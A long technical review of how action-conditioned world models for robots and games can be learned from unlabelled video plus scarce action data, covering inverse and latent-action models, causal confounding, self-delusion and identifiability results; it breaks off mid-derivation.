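# Learning action-conditioned world models from unlabelled video and scarce action data

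## What an action-conditioned world model is and why video alone does not supply one

An action-conditioned world model is a learned system that predicts what an agent will observe next if it takes a given action. The agent may be a robot, a car or a character in a video game. Its observations are usually camera images or screen frames, and its actions are the inputs its controls accept, such as key presses, steering angles or commands to the joints of an arm. Engineers build these models so that an agent can predict the results of an action before taking it in the world, where a bad choice may damage the robot or an object it is handling.

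To learn what actions do, a model needs examples of actions and their results. Action-labelled data, which pairs each observation with the action taken, is slow and expensive to collect because someone has to operate the robot or log the player's keys. There is an enormous amount of action-free video, which shows the world changing but doesn't record the controls used. Much recent research therefore tries to have models learn mostly from video and only a little from labelled recordings.

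### Predicting what follows an action

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines the action-conditioned model as a probability distribution:

p(o′ | h, a)

Here o′ is the next observation, a is the action, and h is the history of everything the agent has seen and done so far. The history matters because one frame rarely shows everything relevant; a picture of a cup from the side does not show whether it is full. A model trained on action-free video lacks a. It learns only p(o′ | h), with a history made of past frames. The ordinary rules of probability connect the two:

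p(o′ | h) = Σₐ π(a | h) · p(o′ | h, a)

The term π(a | h) is the behaviour policy, which describes how the people or robots in the recordings chose their actions. A video predictor therefore averages over the actions the actor might have taken, weighted by how often actors took each one.

A hand above a cup may grasp it, knock it sideways, or come down beside it and miss. In an invented example, people filmed in this position grasp the cup 90 per cent of the time, push it 8 per cent and miss 2 per cent. A good video predictor will then assign 90 per cent probability to the cup rising, which is a correct forecast of what a filmed person does next. But a robot's planner has to predict what happens if the hand comes down three centimetres to the left. The video predictor can't take that movement as an input, so it will still mostly predict a rising cup. An action-conditioned model, given the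 same frame and the leftward command, should assign nearly all its probability to a miss.

Nobody can separate the mixture afterwards using the footage alone, because it shows that cups sometimes rise and sometimes slide but not which command produced each outcome. If an engineer had swapped a robot's "close" and "push" signals, the robot could still produce exactly the same footage.

Averaging in this sense can still produce a sharp picture. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to output a blur of all the possible futures, but a modern video generator samples one of them and renders it sharply. The user can control which one only partly, through a text prompt, and a prompt such as "a hand picks up the cup" specifies the outcome but not the movement that is supposed to bring it about. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a further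 difference in timing. A conventional generator takes one instruction and produces all the frames together, so later frames influence earlier ones, whereas an interactive world model takes a new action at every step and generates the next frame from the past only.

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, quantifies the unavoidable loss of a predictor that does not receive the action. This loss equals the conditional mutual information between action and outcome given the history, which is the number of bits the action adds to the forecast. If a tester chooses grasp, push and miss equally often, and each always has a distinct result, the loss is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits per decision. More video does not reduce this loss. Where actions make no difference to the outcome, the loss is zero and an ordinary video predictor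 is enough.

### What the models are for

The oldest use of an action-conditioned world model is planning. From the current observation, a planner proposes many sequences of actions, runs each through the model, and scores the predicted results by their distance from a goal. The robot executes only the first action of the best sequence, then observes and plans again. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. Replanning after each action limits the effect of prediction errors.

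A world model can also be used to train an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The policy acts inside the model, and a learned reward predictor scores the imagined results. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 this way. It learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, from a fixed set of recordings, without practising in the game itself.

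A laboratory can also test a finished robot policy by running it inside the model and counting its successes, which saves hours on the real machine. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists policy evaluation among the uses of its robot world model, along with planning and live remote operation.

All of these uses send the model actions that the recorded actors may rarely or never have chosen. A planner searches hundreds of candidate actions, and if the model wrongly shows a clumsy one succeeding, the planner may well pick it. A tester needs the model to show a policy failing whenever it would really fail. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks models at three levels. A "plausible" model keeps the scene coherent over time, a "controllable" one also predicts how interventions change it, and an "actionable" one measurably improves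 what an agent does. Realistic video is evidence only that a model is plausible.

### Origins

Researchers in games and robotics began training networks to predict video from actions in the mid-2010s. *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2015) predicted game frames from earlier frames and the player's inputs, and in some games the predictions stayed useful for control over about 100 steps. *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction* (Finn, Goodfellow and Levine, 2016) did the same for a robot pushing objects, using a dataset of 59,000 interactions. *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (Finn and Levine, 2016) then used such predictions to plan pushes on a real robot, including pushes of objects absent from the training data. Finn and Levine call that data "entirely unlabeled" because no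 human annotated it, but it did include the robot's own commands. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained controllers inside learned simulations and revived the term "world model". In all this work the researchers had a record of the actions, since their own robot or game emulator produced the footage. *Learning Predictive Models From Observation and Interaction* (Schmeckpeper, Xie and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to add footage from other sources. Its probabilistic model treated the action as a known variable in robot recordings and as an unknown one in videos of people. A robot that planned with this model could use tools after "observing" humans, although no robot video in the training set showed tool use.

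### Inverse models, forward models and latent actions

Nearly every later method uses two kinds of component. A forward dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and an action, so it is the simplest, one-step form of an action-conditioned world model. An inverse dynamics model infers the action from the observations before and after it.

Inferring an action after the fact is easier than predicting it. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), who applied the idea to Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, point out that a model of behaviour has to infer what a player intends, while an inverse model can use later frames that show what the player did. If the view swings left between two frames, for example, the mouse moved left. They therefore expected an inverse model to need far fewer labelled hours, and used theirs to add pseudo-labels (action labels predicted by a model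 rather than recorded) to web video.

Zhu's account also makes clear why an inverse model can turn a video predictor into something more useful. The joint probability of the next action and the next observation splits in two ways:

π(a | h) · p(o′ | h, a) = p(o′ | h) · p(a | h, o′)

The right side contains a video predictor, which needs no labels, and an inverse model, which needs some. Dividing both sides by π(a | h) leaves the action-conditioned model. Much of the field hopes to obtain the model this way, but the approach can fail. If no recorded actor took action a in situation h, π(a | h) is zero and the division is impossible. The inverse model must also be accurate on the video, not only on the labelled recordings used to train it. Finally, the resulting prediction is observational. It describes what usually follows an action in the data, which may differ from what would follow if someone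 imposed the action.

Latent-action models start without any labels. They train an inverse and a forward model together on pairs of neighbouring frames, o and o′:

z = IDM(o, o′)

ô′ = FDM(o, z)

The inverse model (IDM) takes both frames and outputs a short code z, the latent action. The forward model (FDM) takes the first frame and z and outputs a prediction ô′ of the second frame o′. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the reconstruction error, such as the squared difference between o′ and ô′.

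The code z must be narrow. If it could hold a whole image, the inverse model would copy o′ into it, the forward model would copy it out, and the error would fall to zero without either model learning anything about actions. Designers therefore restrict z to a few discrete codes, as in the game model Genie, or to a short vector. Gao and colleagues use a vector and penalise the amount of information it carries, with the penalty weighted by a constant β. Because the forward model already has the first frame, the most efficient use of a narrow code is to describe what changed. In first-person footage, most of that change comes from the camera wearer's movement.

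The codes largely capture actions, but they also capture other changes in the picture, such as a car passing the window, because the reconstruction error does not distinguish this exogenous noise from the movement of a hand. The codes also have no fixed meaning. One may happen to correspond to "reach left", but a robot cannot execute it until someone uses labelled data to link the codes to real controls, a step known as grounding. Pseudo-labels do not need grounding because they are already in the units of the real controls, but the inverse model that produces them needs labelled data.

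### How researchers score a predicted video

Most recent world models are video diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from corrupted clips and can then turn pure noise into a new clip by a series of corrections. Four measures of their output appear throughout the literature:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the average squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, and higher is better.
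- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and local structure patch by patch, with 1 for identical images.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is the distance between two images in the internal features of a trained vision network, and lower is better.
- FVD (Fréchet video distance) compares the statistics of a whole set of generated clips with those of a set of real ones, and lower is better.

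PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare a predicted frame with the frame that followed, so they penalise a model that ignores the action, but the penalty can be small. In the cup scene, most of the picture is table and wall, so a model that renders those accurately but moves the gripper to the wrong place may still score well. FVD does not compare each generated clip with its true continuation, so a model could score well by producing realistic clips that ignore the action. For a counterfactual action, one that the recorded actor did not take, there is no true frame to compare with unless somebody resets the scene and tries the action.

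### How much footage there is

Gao and colleagues tabulate the robot datasets used by earlier world models alongside their own collection of human video. For Minecraft, Baker and colleagues report the amount of web video, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says Dreamer 4 used about 2,500 hours of labelled play.

| Footage | Hours | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| DROID, a robot arm in 564 scenes | 350 | Yes |
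| AgiBot World, two-armed robots | 2,900 | Yes |
| DreamDojo's first-person human video | 44,711 | No robot actions; tracked hand poses for about 2 per cent |
| Minecraft play with logged controls | about 2,500 | Yes |
| Minecraft video from the web, as found | about 270,000 | No |
| The same, after filtering | about 70,000 | No |

Minecraft has about a hundred times as much raw web video as labelled play. DreamDojo's human video is 15 times as long as AgiBot World and well over a hundred times as long as DROID.

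These ratios have been changing. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) adds more than 3,500 hours on a single inexpensive two-armed robot. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) uses about 20,500 hours from 16 types of robot, and *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) uses 30,000 hours of robot data. The company Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours of manipulation recordings in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Its later announcement, *GEN-1*, raised the total to half a million hours of real-world data. Collections of human video have grown too. *HumanNet* (2026) assembles a million hours, and Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained a robot model on more than a million.

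Data for a particular robot doing a particular task is still scarce, even though robot data as a whole is not so scarce anymore. In the 30,000-hour corpus of *GE-Act 2.0*, one robot model had fewer than five hours of recordings in 10 of its 20 skill groups. A laboratory with a new arm and a new task is in much the same position as before, or worse off, because the large datasets come from other robots that use different commands.

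The phrase "internet-scale" also needs some care. DreamDojo's developers commissioned all but about 900 of its 44,711 hours of video through crowdsourcing rather than taking them from the open web, and the footage was filmed from roughly the actor's viewpoint. Baker and colleagues did search the web, but kept only about a quarter of what they found. They excluded footage with logos or a player's face on the screen, footage from other devices, and footage of other game modes. These results show what curated video from the actor's viewpoint can do. They do not establish that the same methods would work on television, sport and holiday clips, which have cuts and distant cameras and are more like most internet video.

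### Four things that video may lack

Action labels are the most obvious thing missing from video, and they may be the easiest to supply when nothing else is missing. In Minecraft they are almost the only thing missing, because the players in web videos control the same character with the same mouse and keyboard as the artificial agent. An inverse model trained on logged play can therefore label their videos directly.

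Human video also shows a different body from the robot's. A hand has five fingers and soft skin, while many grippers have two rigid jaws, so even a perfect record of every finger joint would not give the robot commands it could execute. Schmeckpeper and colleagues already treated this difference in embodiment as a separate problem from the missing labels, with its own remedy. Gao and colleagues assume that the physics of contact is largely the same for both bodies. They learn it from human video, then reset the part of the network that takes in actions and train it again on the target robot. This second stage, called post-training, needs labelled data from the robot itself.

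Video also lacks varied and failed behaviour, and labelled data is often no better. People seldom film themselves missing a cup. Gao and colleagues observe that robot datasets consist mostly of expert demonstrations, and they blame this for world models that barely respond to counterfactual actions. Even if every frame is labelled, a dataset of clean grasps contains no near misses. A model trained on it may show the cup rising whatever the gripper does, an error known as optimism bias. Correcting this requires footage of clumsy, random or deliberately bad actions, which neither pseudo-labels nor latent actions can create from recordings of success.

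Finally, video often omits why people act as they do. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes video as a partial and lossy record of the world that often leaves out physical states as well as actions. Someone who snatches up a cup may know that it is empty, while someone who lifts it slowly may know that it is full of coffee. The video shows neither what is in the cup nor what the person knows. A model trained on such scenes could learn that fast lifting prevents spills, and a robot that relied on this would spill the coffee. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) states the general rule that passive prediction does not determine what would happen under alternative actions without further assumptions or interventions. Action labels alone do not remove this problem, because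 they record what the person did but not what the person knew.

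## Causal theory: what follows an action versus what the action causes

Causal theory explains what a model gets wrong when recordings leave out what the actor knew, and under what conditions it gets nothing wrong.

A network fitted to labelled recordings learns the observational prediction p(o′ | h, a). A planner sets the action itself, so it needs the interventional prediction p(o′ | h, do(a)), which is the distribution of o′ if the action were set to a regardless of what the actor would have chosen. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

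### When the two predictions agree

What follows an action in situation h is the same as what the action causes if there is no confounder (a factor outside h that influences both the choice of action and the outcome) and every action of interest occurs in the data for h with nonzero probability. Yu also requires that an imposed action have the same effect as the same action freely chosen. A label such as "brake" fails this test if it covers both a tap and a stamp on the pedal.

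To prove this, let Y(a) be the outcome that action a would bring. If there is no confounder, then among people with the same h, Y(a) has the same distribution for those who took a as for everybody. For those who took a, Y(a) is the outcome the camera recorded. The recorded outcomes therefore give the distribution of Y(a) for everybody with that h.

Whether a factor is a confounder depends on what the model receives. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) gives Atari games as a favourable case, because a human player knows only as much about the game's internal state as the picture and sound reveal. Recordings of such play are as good as an experiment, provided that players try every action. Driving is less favourable, because a human driver may see a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and brake before the pedestrian walks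 into the car camera's narrower view. A robot that learns from the camera may wrongly infer that braking makes pedestrians appear, and so avoid braking in order to prevent collisions.

Robot data can have the same defect. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes training data collected with better sensors than the deployed robot will have, so the recorded decisions reflect information the robot lacks. Even in the Atari case, the defect can appear if the model's memory is too short. A player may remember what was behind a door five minutes ago, but a world model that receives only the last few seconds of play lacks that information.

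### A road with invisible ice

In this invented example, ice covers the road half the time and does not show on video. Drivers can feel it through the steering and usually respond by braking early.

| Road | Share of drives | Drivers who brake early | Car stops in time if early | Car stops in time if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dry | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Braking early succeeds more often than braking late both on ice (0.6 versus 0.2) and on a dry road (1.0 versus 0.9). In the recordings, however, late braking has the higher overall success rate, because 90 per cent of the drivers who brake early are on ice, while 90 per cent of those who brake late are on a dry road. The overall rates are 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.64 for early braking and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83 for late braking.

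If an engineer imposes the action, the choice no longer depends on the ice, so the road is icy half the time for both early and late braking. Early braking then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.80, and late braking with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. A planner that relied on the recorded figures would brake late and fail to stop 45 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent.

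The figure of 0.64 isn't a mistake. It is the right forecast for a passenger who notices the driver braking early, because early braking is a sign of ice. The formulas differ only in how they weight the hidden factor u:

p(o′ | h, a) = Σᵤ p(o′ | h, u, a) · p(u | h, a)

p(o′ | h, do(a)) = Σᵤ p(o′ | h, u, a) · p(u | h)

If the recordings included the state of the road, an analyst could compute the second line directly. Without it, more footage will only make the estimates of 0.64 and 0.83 more precise, and will never move them towards 0.80 and 0.55.

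### Different worlds with the same recordings

Yu proves that no method can, in general, extract the causal effect from the same data. The proof uses pairs of worlds that produce identical recordings but respond differently to an imposed action.

One pair of worlds has a hidden confounder, a coin toss. Suppose a filmed person tosses a coin off camera and presses a button whenever it lands heads, and a lamp lights with each press. In the first world, the button lights the lamp. In the second, the button is a dummy, and a hidden mechanism lights the lamp whenever the coin lands heads. Both worlds produce the same video, with a press and a lit lamp half the time and neither the other half. If the person is forced to press every time, the lamp always lights in the first world but lights only half the time in the second. The recordings contain plenty of presses, so the problem is not a lack of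 coverage.

The two worlds in the other pair differ in the effect of an action that nobody takes. Suppose no driver in the recordings ever pulls the handbrake at speed. In one world the handbrake would stop the car safely, and in the other it would spin the car off the road. The recordings are again identical, this time without a hidden factor. A network given the handbrake as input will still produce a video, because it produces one for any input, but the data don't determine whether the car spins. A prediction that everything turns out well (the optimism bias of the previous section) fits such data as well as a correct one.

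Most actions are taken sometimes but not always, and this partial coverage limits the error in estimating their effects from recordings. If everybody in situation h were made to take action a, a share π(a | h) of them would have taken it anyway, and the recorded outcomes are correct for this group. The recordings contain no information about what a would do for the rest, so the observational probability of any outcome can be wrong by at most 1 − π(a | h). Half the drivers brake early, so the error for early braking cannot exceed 0.5, and it is actually 0.16. In the earlier cup example, 2 per cent of people miss, so the limit for the movement that misses is 0.98, which rules out almost nothing. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the unusual actions that a planner tries out.

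Predicting the video before the action doesn't solve this problem. Yu mainly studies world-action models, which are robot policies that predict a future and then the action that goes with it. With unlimited data and perfect training, a world-action model that only imitates chooses each action with the demonstrators' frequency p(a | h), as does a policy that copies actions directly. An engineer can combine a world-action model's probabilities into p(o′ | h, a) by the division described in the previous section, but the result is a causal prediction only if the conditions above hold. Yu grants that predicting video may still help in practice, for example by making better use of limited data.

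### What one trial is worth

Yu also calculates the value of a single experiment. An agent can repeat a familiar action, which always earns 1/2, or try one that no demonstrator took. The unfamiliar action earns 1 in one possible world and 0 in another, and the recordings are the same in both. Regret is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best available choice. If the agent takes the unfamiliar action with probability p, its regret is (1 − p)/2 in the favourable world and p/2 in the unfavourable one. The larger of these is at least 1/4, and is exactly 1/4 when the agent chooses by tossing a coin. An imitator always repeats the familiar action, so its worst-case regret is 1/2. After one trial of the unfamiliar action, the agent knows which world it is in and can choose with zero regret.

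The construction favours experiments because its outcomes have no randomness, so one trial is enough, and because the regret does not include the harm from a trial that goes badly. On the icy road, a single stop would prove little. An engineer would need about 50 imposed stops of each kind to distinguish proportions of 0.80 and 0.55 at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. That is still very few, given that no amount of footage could distinguish them.

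Confounded footage is still informative. In the braking example, half the drivers braked early and 64 per cent of those stopped, so the recordings alone place the success rate of imposed early braking between 0.32 and 0.82. Gasse and colleagues use this kind of information by fitting one model with a hidden variable to recordings and experiments together, labelling each episode by whether the actor may have had private knowledge. They prove that, in the limit of large datasets, adding the recordings gives better guarantees than experiments alone. They test the method on two toy problems.

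### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Hidden facts can also mislead a model while it is running. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and explain it with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The recordings used to train the model show which box the expert opens and what is inside, but not what the expert knew. Every box opened in the recordings contains a prize.

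Now the model has to choose a box. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random and adds this choice to its history. It then predicts the contents as if the expert had chosen, and assigns probability 1 to a prize when the correct probability is 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the belief about the prize's location θ after an action a is proportional to P(θ) · P(a | θ). The factor P(a | θ) is informative when the expert acts, because the expert's choice depends on θ. Applying the do-operator to the model's action removes this factor, as it should, because the model chose without knowing θ.

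In the icy-road example, the same error can spread through a long prediction. If an engineer commands late braking, a model that treats the command as a driver's decision lowers the probability of ice from 0.5 to 0.1. It will then show the rest of the drive on a dry road nine times out of ten, although the engineer's command is not evidence about the road.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent, and the recorded expert chose the best one 60 per cent of the time. In two of the three runs that treated the model's past choices as evidence, the model settled mostly on a wrong machine. In all three runs that treated them as interventions, it came to favour the best one. These six runs of twenty rounds each illustrate the mechanism but are too few to measure how often it causes failure.

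Ortega and colleagues describe self-delusion as unrelated to observational confounding. Both involve a hidden variable, but the remedies are different. Someone who knows the full causal model of the boxes can still produce a delusion by conditioning on the model's own choices, and can remove it by deleting one factor. That fix isn't available to someone who has only the confounded driving records, because the ice does not appear in them. The researchers can train the delusion away if an expert is present to show the right action after each of the model's own choices. They leave the problem open for a fixed set of demonstrations, and point out that it would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence.

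Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. They argue that a model can learn the structure of a task from recordings, which takes a lot of data, and then lose the delusion with relatively little training on the results of its own actions. They test this on a padlock with 15 switches, where ten positions of the secret code are fixed and five vary from game to game. The recorded experts know the whole code, so the lock opens whenever they finish flipping switches. A model trained on their games predicts that its own guesses will open the lock too.

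Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between the model's prediction that the lock would open and the true probability. Further training on the model's own games reduced this measure from 1.39 to 0.18. The model opened about the same share of locks before this training (16.3 per cent) as after it (17.1 per cent). A model trained only on random play opened 0.05 per cent.

The result supports learning from experts first and correcting the delusion afterwards. It is weaker evidence that the correction takes little training, because the second stage ran for 2,000 training steps, as many as the first, and Douglas and colleagues do not report how few would have been enough. Their formal treatment also covers only simple, single-step hidden facts. Any such correction needs an environment in which the model's actions have real consequences, which a collection of videos cannot provide.

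Douglas and colleagues identify a related error about future actions. In a game of three rounds, a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Among random players, those who open with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them later pick a heart. A model trained on their games will therefore rate a diamond as the worse opening, although it begins the only sequence that always wins. A world model can make the same mistake if a planner gives it only the next action and uses it to predict a distant result. If the planner supplies the whole sequence, the prediction no longer depends on the recorded players' later choices.

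Ortega and colleagues state that self-delusion does not arise without hidden confounders, and that its effect should be negligible where the observations reveal nearly everything about the hidden facts. If the ice were plainly visible, the model would learn nothing new about the road from a command to brake late.

### When the action is itself a guess

Everything so far assumes that somebody recorded the action. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge that the conditions for causal prediction hold in fully instrumented simulators and in many tabletop robot set-ups, where the log contains the commands and everything the controller knew. Unlabelled human video doesn't contain everything the person knew, and an inverse model or a hand-tracking system has to estimate the action.

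Resetting the scene and trying again would solve the problem for a robot with logged commands, but it is not enough when the action is inferred from video of a human hand. A laboratory can set out the same cup and have a robot perform the inferred movement. If the result differs from the world model's prediction, the error may be in the world model, the inferred action or the translation from hand to gripper. Yu and colleagues call this "pipeline entanglement" and conclude that any claim about the effects of actions is then a claim about the whole pipeline.

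Guessed actions can also create confounding where there was none. An inverse model looks at the frames after the action, so its label depends partly on the outcome. Suppose the drivers on the half-icy road choose early or late braking by tossing a coin, so their true actions are unconfounded. If the inverse model infers the moment of braking from how sharply the car slows, it may label every early braking on ice as late. The labels then depend on whether the road is icy, which also affects success. Only drives on dry roads are labelled "early", and their success rate is 1.00, whereas the success rate that early braking would cause across all drives is 0.80.

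A better inverse model would reduce this error but might not remove it. Zhu notes that several actions may produce similar outcomes, in which case the frames do not show which one occurred. A hand can hold a cup lightly or tightly without any visible difference. Wu and colleagues also warn that when the video is synthetic, the generator that produces the clips and the inverse model that labels them can reinforce each other's errors unless somebody checks that the inferred actions have the intended effects.

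### Interventions, rich histories and varied behaviour

Wu and colleagues conclude from problems of this kind that "scaling world models needs interventions, not just more clips". They argue that more passive video widens the range of scenes but leaves hidden states, physical causes, the meaning of actions and the probabilities of outcomes underdetermined. They want data in which one action or one physical property changes while the starting point stays the same. Wang and colleagues make a similar case for robot data, because skilled demonstrators choose actions that already suit the scene. They ask for recordings with branch points, perturbed actions and failures.

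The theorems show that footage can be insufficient, not that it usually is. There are decent reasons to think the gap between what follows an action and what the action causes is often small.

One possibility is that a long history reveals the hidden factor. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics*, study factors such as mass, friction and gravity, which a single frame cannot determine but the motion of objects may reveal. They prove that the interventional distribution is recoverable if an estimate of the hidden factor converges to its true value and that factor accounts for all the confounding. Their interventions are changes to the scene, such as moving or removing an object, rather than actions by an agent, but the same reasoning applies to actions. The theorem assumes that the history is rich enough to reveal the factor,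 which is in doubt for real video.

Another reason is that people's behaviour varies. Some drivers don't notice the ice, and others brake early out of habit. The table below varies the braking example to show how much each consideration helps. In two of the rows, the video also contains a visual cue to the state of the road, while drivers still respond to the actual ice. In the last row there is no cue, but drivers respond to the ice less consistently.

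| Version of the example | Recorded success, early / late | Imposed success, early / late |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.55 |
| Cue right 95% of the time; road looks dry | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.87 |
| Cue right 99% of the time; road looks dry | 0.97 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.89 |
| Drivers brake early on 60% of icy and 40% of dry drives | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.55 |

A cue that is right 95 per cent of the time makes the errors much smaller, but the ranking of actions based on the recordings is still wrong for roads that look dry. Only 5 per cent of those roads are icy, but ice is present in 32 per cent of the cases where drivers brake early, because drivers tend to do so when they feel ice that the camera missed. With a cue that is right 99 per cent of the time, the ranking is correct. Varied behaviour corrects the ranking without any cue and leaves errors of only 0.04 and 0.07.

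Recordings can also contain other people's experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely by imitation on a game with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. The recorded expert first altered each variable to see what it affected, then used what it found to raise a chosen variable. D never influenced E in the training episodes, but in the test episodes it had the strongest influence on E. The agent discovered this by experiment and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched rules based on correlation.

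This is good evidence that passive data can teach a strategy for finding causes. It is less relevant to a model that has to predict the effects of actions from footage alone, because every intervention in the recordings was labelled, the supply of episodes was unlimited, and the agent could experiment during the test. But Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Faria and colleagues in which a network inferred causal relations from data containing unmarked interventions, which is closer to learning from unlabelled video.

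The case for rich histories seems strongest where motion soon reveals the hidden factor, such as the weight of a swinging object. It is weaker where the hidden factor is private knowledge or the force of a grip. A rich history also does not improve coverage. If nobody ever pulls the handbrake, even a perfect view of the road will not show what the handbrake does, so on this point Wu and colleagues are right that somebody has to try it.

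### The size of the error in real data

None of these theorems gives the size of the error in an actual collection of driving or kitchen videos. Yu proves that certain pairs of worlds are indistinguishable, but whether real kitchens resemble such a pair has to be tested empirically. Yu's main results also assume unlimited data and perfect training. In a real model, errors from limited data or a poor network may be much larger or much smaller than those from confounding.

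Simulations cannot supply the missing number either, because their designers choose how strong the confounding is. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results on three artificial decision problems with a hidden factor. A method that used a recorded clue to the factor received about 65 per cent more reward than a standard method that ignored the clue, and its advantage grew as the confounding became stronger. Some of that advantage may come simply from having more information.

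An analyst also cannot determine the size of the error from the recordings, because worlds with large and small errors may produce the same recordings. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) states more generally that, without further causal assumptions or information, the observed variables do not usually determine the effect of an action. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the error by resetting a scene and executing several actions from the same starting point. Researchers can do this with a cup on a laboratory table, but they cannot reset the scene in an old web video.

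## Statistical theory: when actions can be recovered from video without labels

Even if no private knowledge confounds the recordings, a model trained on action-free video has to separate the changes an agent caused from all the others. Statistical theory covers whether this is possible and how much data it takes. Both depend mostly on what else moves in the video and how varied the recorded behaviour is.

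### Telling an agent from its surroundings

*Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that uses video to build a decoder that turns each frame into one of a limited number of codes. Ideally the code captures the agent's state, such as its position in a maze, and nothing else. The learner then freezes the decoder and trains an agent by trial and error on the codes alone.

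The basic setting is a block MDP. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice, an agent in state s takes action a, and the next state s′ follows a distribution T(s′ | s, a). In a block MDP, the agent observes a frame o drawn from a distribution q(o | s) instead of the state itself. Two different states never produce the same frame, so a perfect decoder could always recover the state. The distribution q may add noise, such as camera grain, that is independent from one frame to the next.

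An exogenous block MDP adds a background variable ξ, such as the positions of passing cars. The background affects the frame but neither responds to the agent's actions nor influences the agent's state. Unlike camera grain, the background carries over from one frame to the next. A car on the left of one frame will be a little further along in the next, so a model can predict the video better by tracking the car.

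Without such a background, two common methods can recover the states from video alone. Forward modelling trains the decoder to produce codes that predict a later frame. Temporal contrastive learning trains it to distinguish pairs of frames from the same video from mismatched pairs. Misra and colleagues prove that both methods succeed with an amount of video that grows only polynomially with the number of states and the episode length. They assume that the video covers every reachable state, that the recorded actors ignore the noise, that the networks can represent the correct solution, and that different states lead to detectably different futures.

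The guarantee fails when the video has a background that changes on its own. The proof uses a row of lights, one of which the agent controls. The agent can toggle its light or leave it alone, and it earns a reward of 1 if the light ends up on. In the recordings, the agent toggles its light a third of the time, and every other light flips by itself a third of the time. The videos therefore have exactly the same statistics whichever light the agent controls, so it is impossible to identify that light from any amount of footage.

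To be safe in every case, a decoder must keep track of all the lights. With 25 lights that takes 2²⁵ codes, or about 34 million, although two would be enough if the learner knew which light mattered. Misra and colleagues prove that a decoder with at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) codes will leave the agent more than ε short of the best reward in some world. For ε = 0.01, about 17 million codes can be too few. Neither more video nor more practice afterwards helps, because the agent receives only the frozen codes. Action-labelled recordings would avoid the problem, and the amount of data needed would grow only polynomially.

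The theorem applies to compact, frozen representations and counts discrete codes. A network that outputs 25 separate numbers could easily record all 25 lights, and the choice among them could be made later. The theorem also describes a worst case. Misra and colleagues expect latent-action methods to fail on problems like this one but to do well in 3D games, where the player's action usually explains most of the change on the screen.

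They checked the theory in a 12 × 12 grid, where an agent walks to a key, and in two first-person shooting games built on the ViZDoom platform. They overlaid ten coloured diamonds as a background, which started each episode in random places and moved along fixed paths. Without diamonds, both methods produced codes that let an agent learn the tasks. Diamonds that jumped at random in every frame did little harm to forward modelling in the grid. When the diamonds moved smoothly, contrastive learning failed completely, perhaps because tracking a diamond is enough to tell whether two frames belong together. Forward modelling still worked, though much less well in the grid, and it got worse with larger or more numerous diamonds. ACRO, an earlier method that trains on labelled recordings by predicting the action from a pair of frames, still did well. These results fit the theory, but they cannot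 show an exponential gap, and ten diamonds are a much simpler background than a street.

### What a linear latent-action model encodes

A latent-action model does not have to track every light. Its narrow code z has to describe only what changed between two frames, and which changes it describes depends on their size. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, replace the neural networks with linear maps so that they can work out the result of training exactly. They suppose that each observation is the previous one plus the action's effect q and noise e:

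o′ = o + q + e

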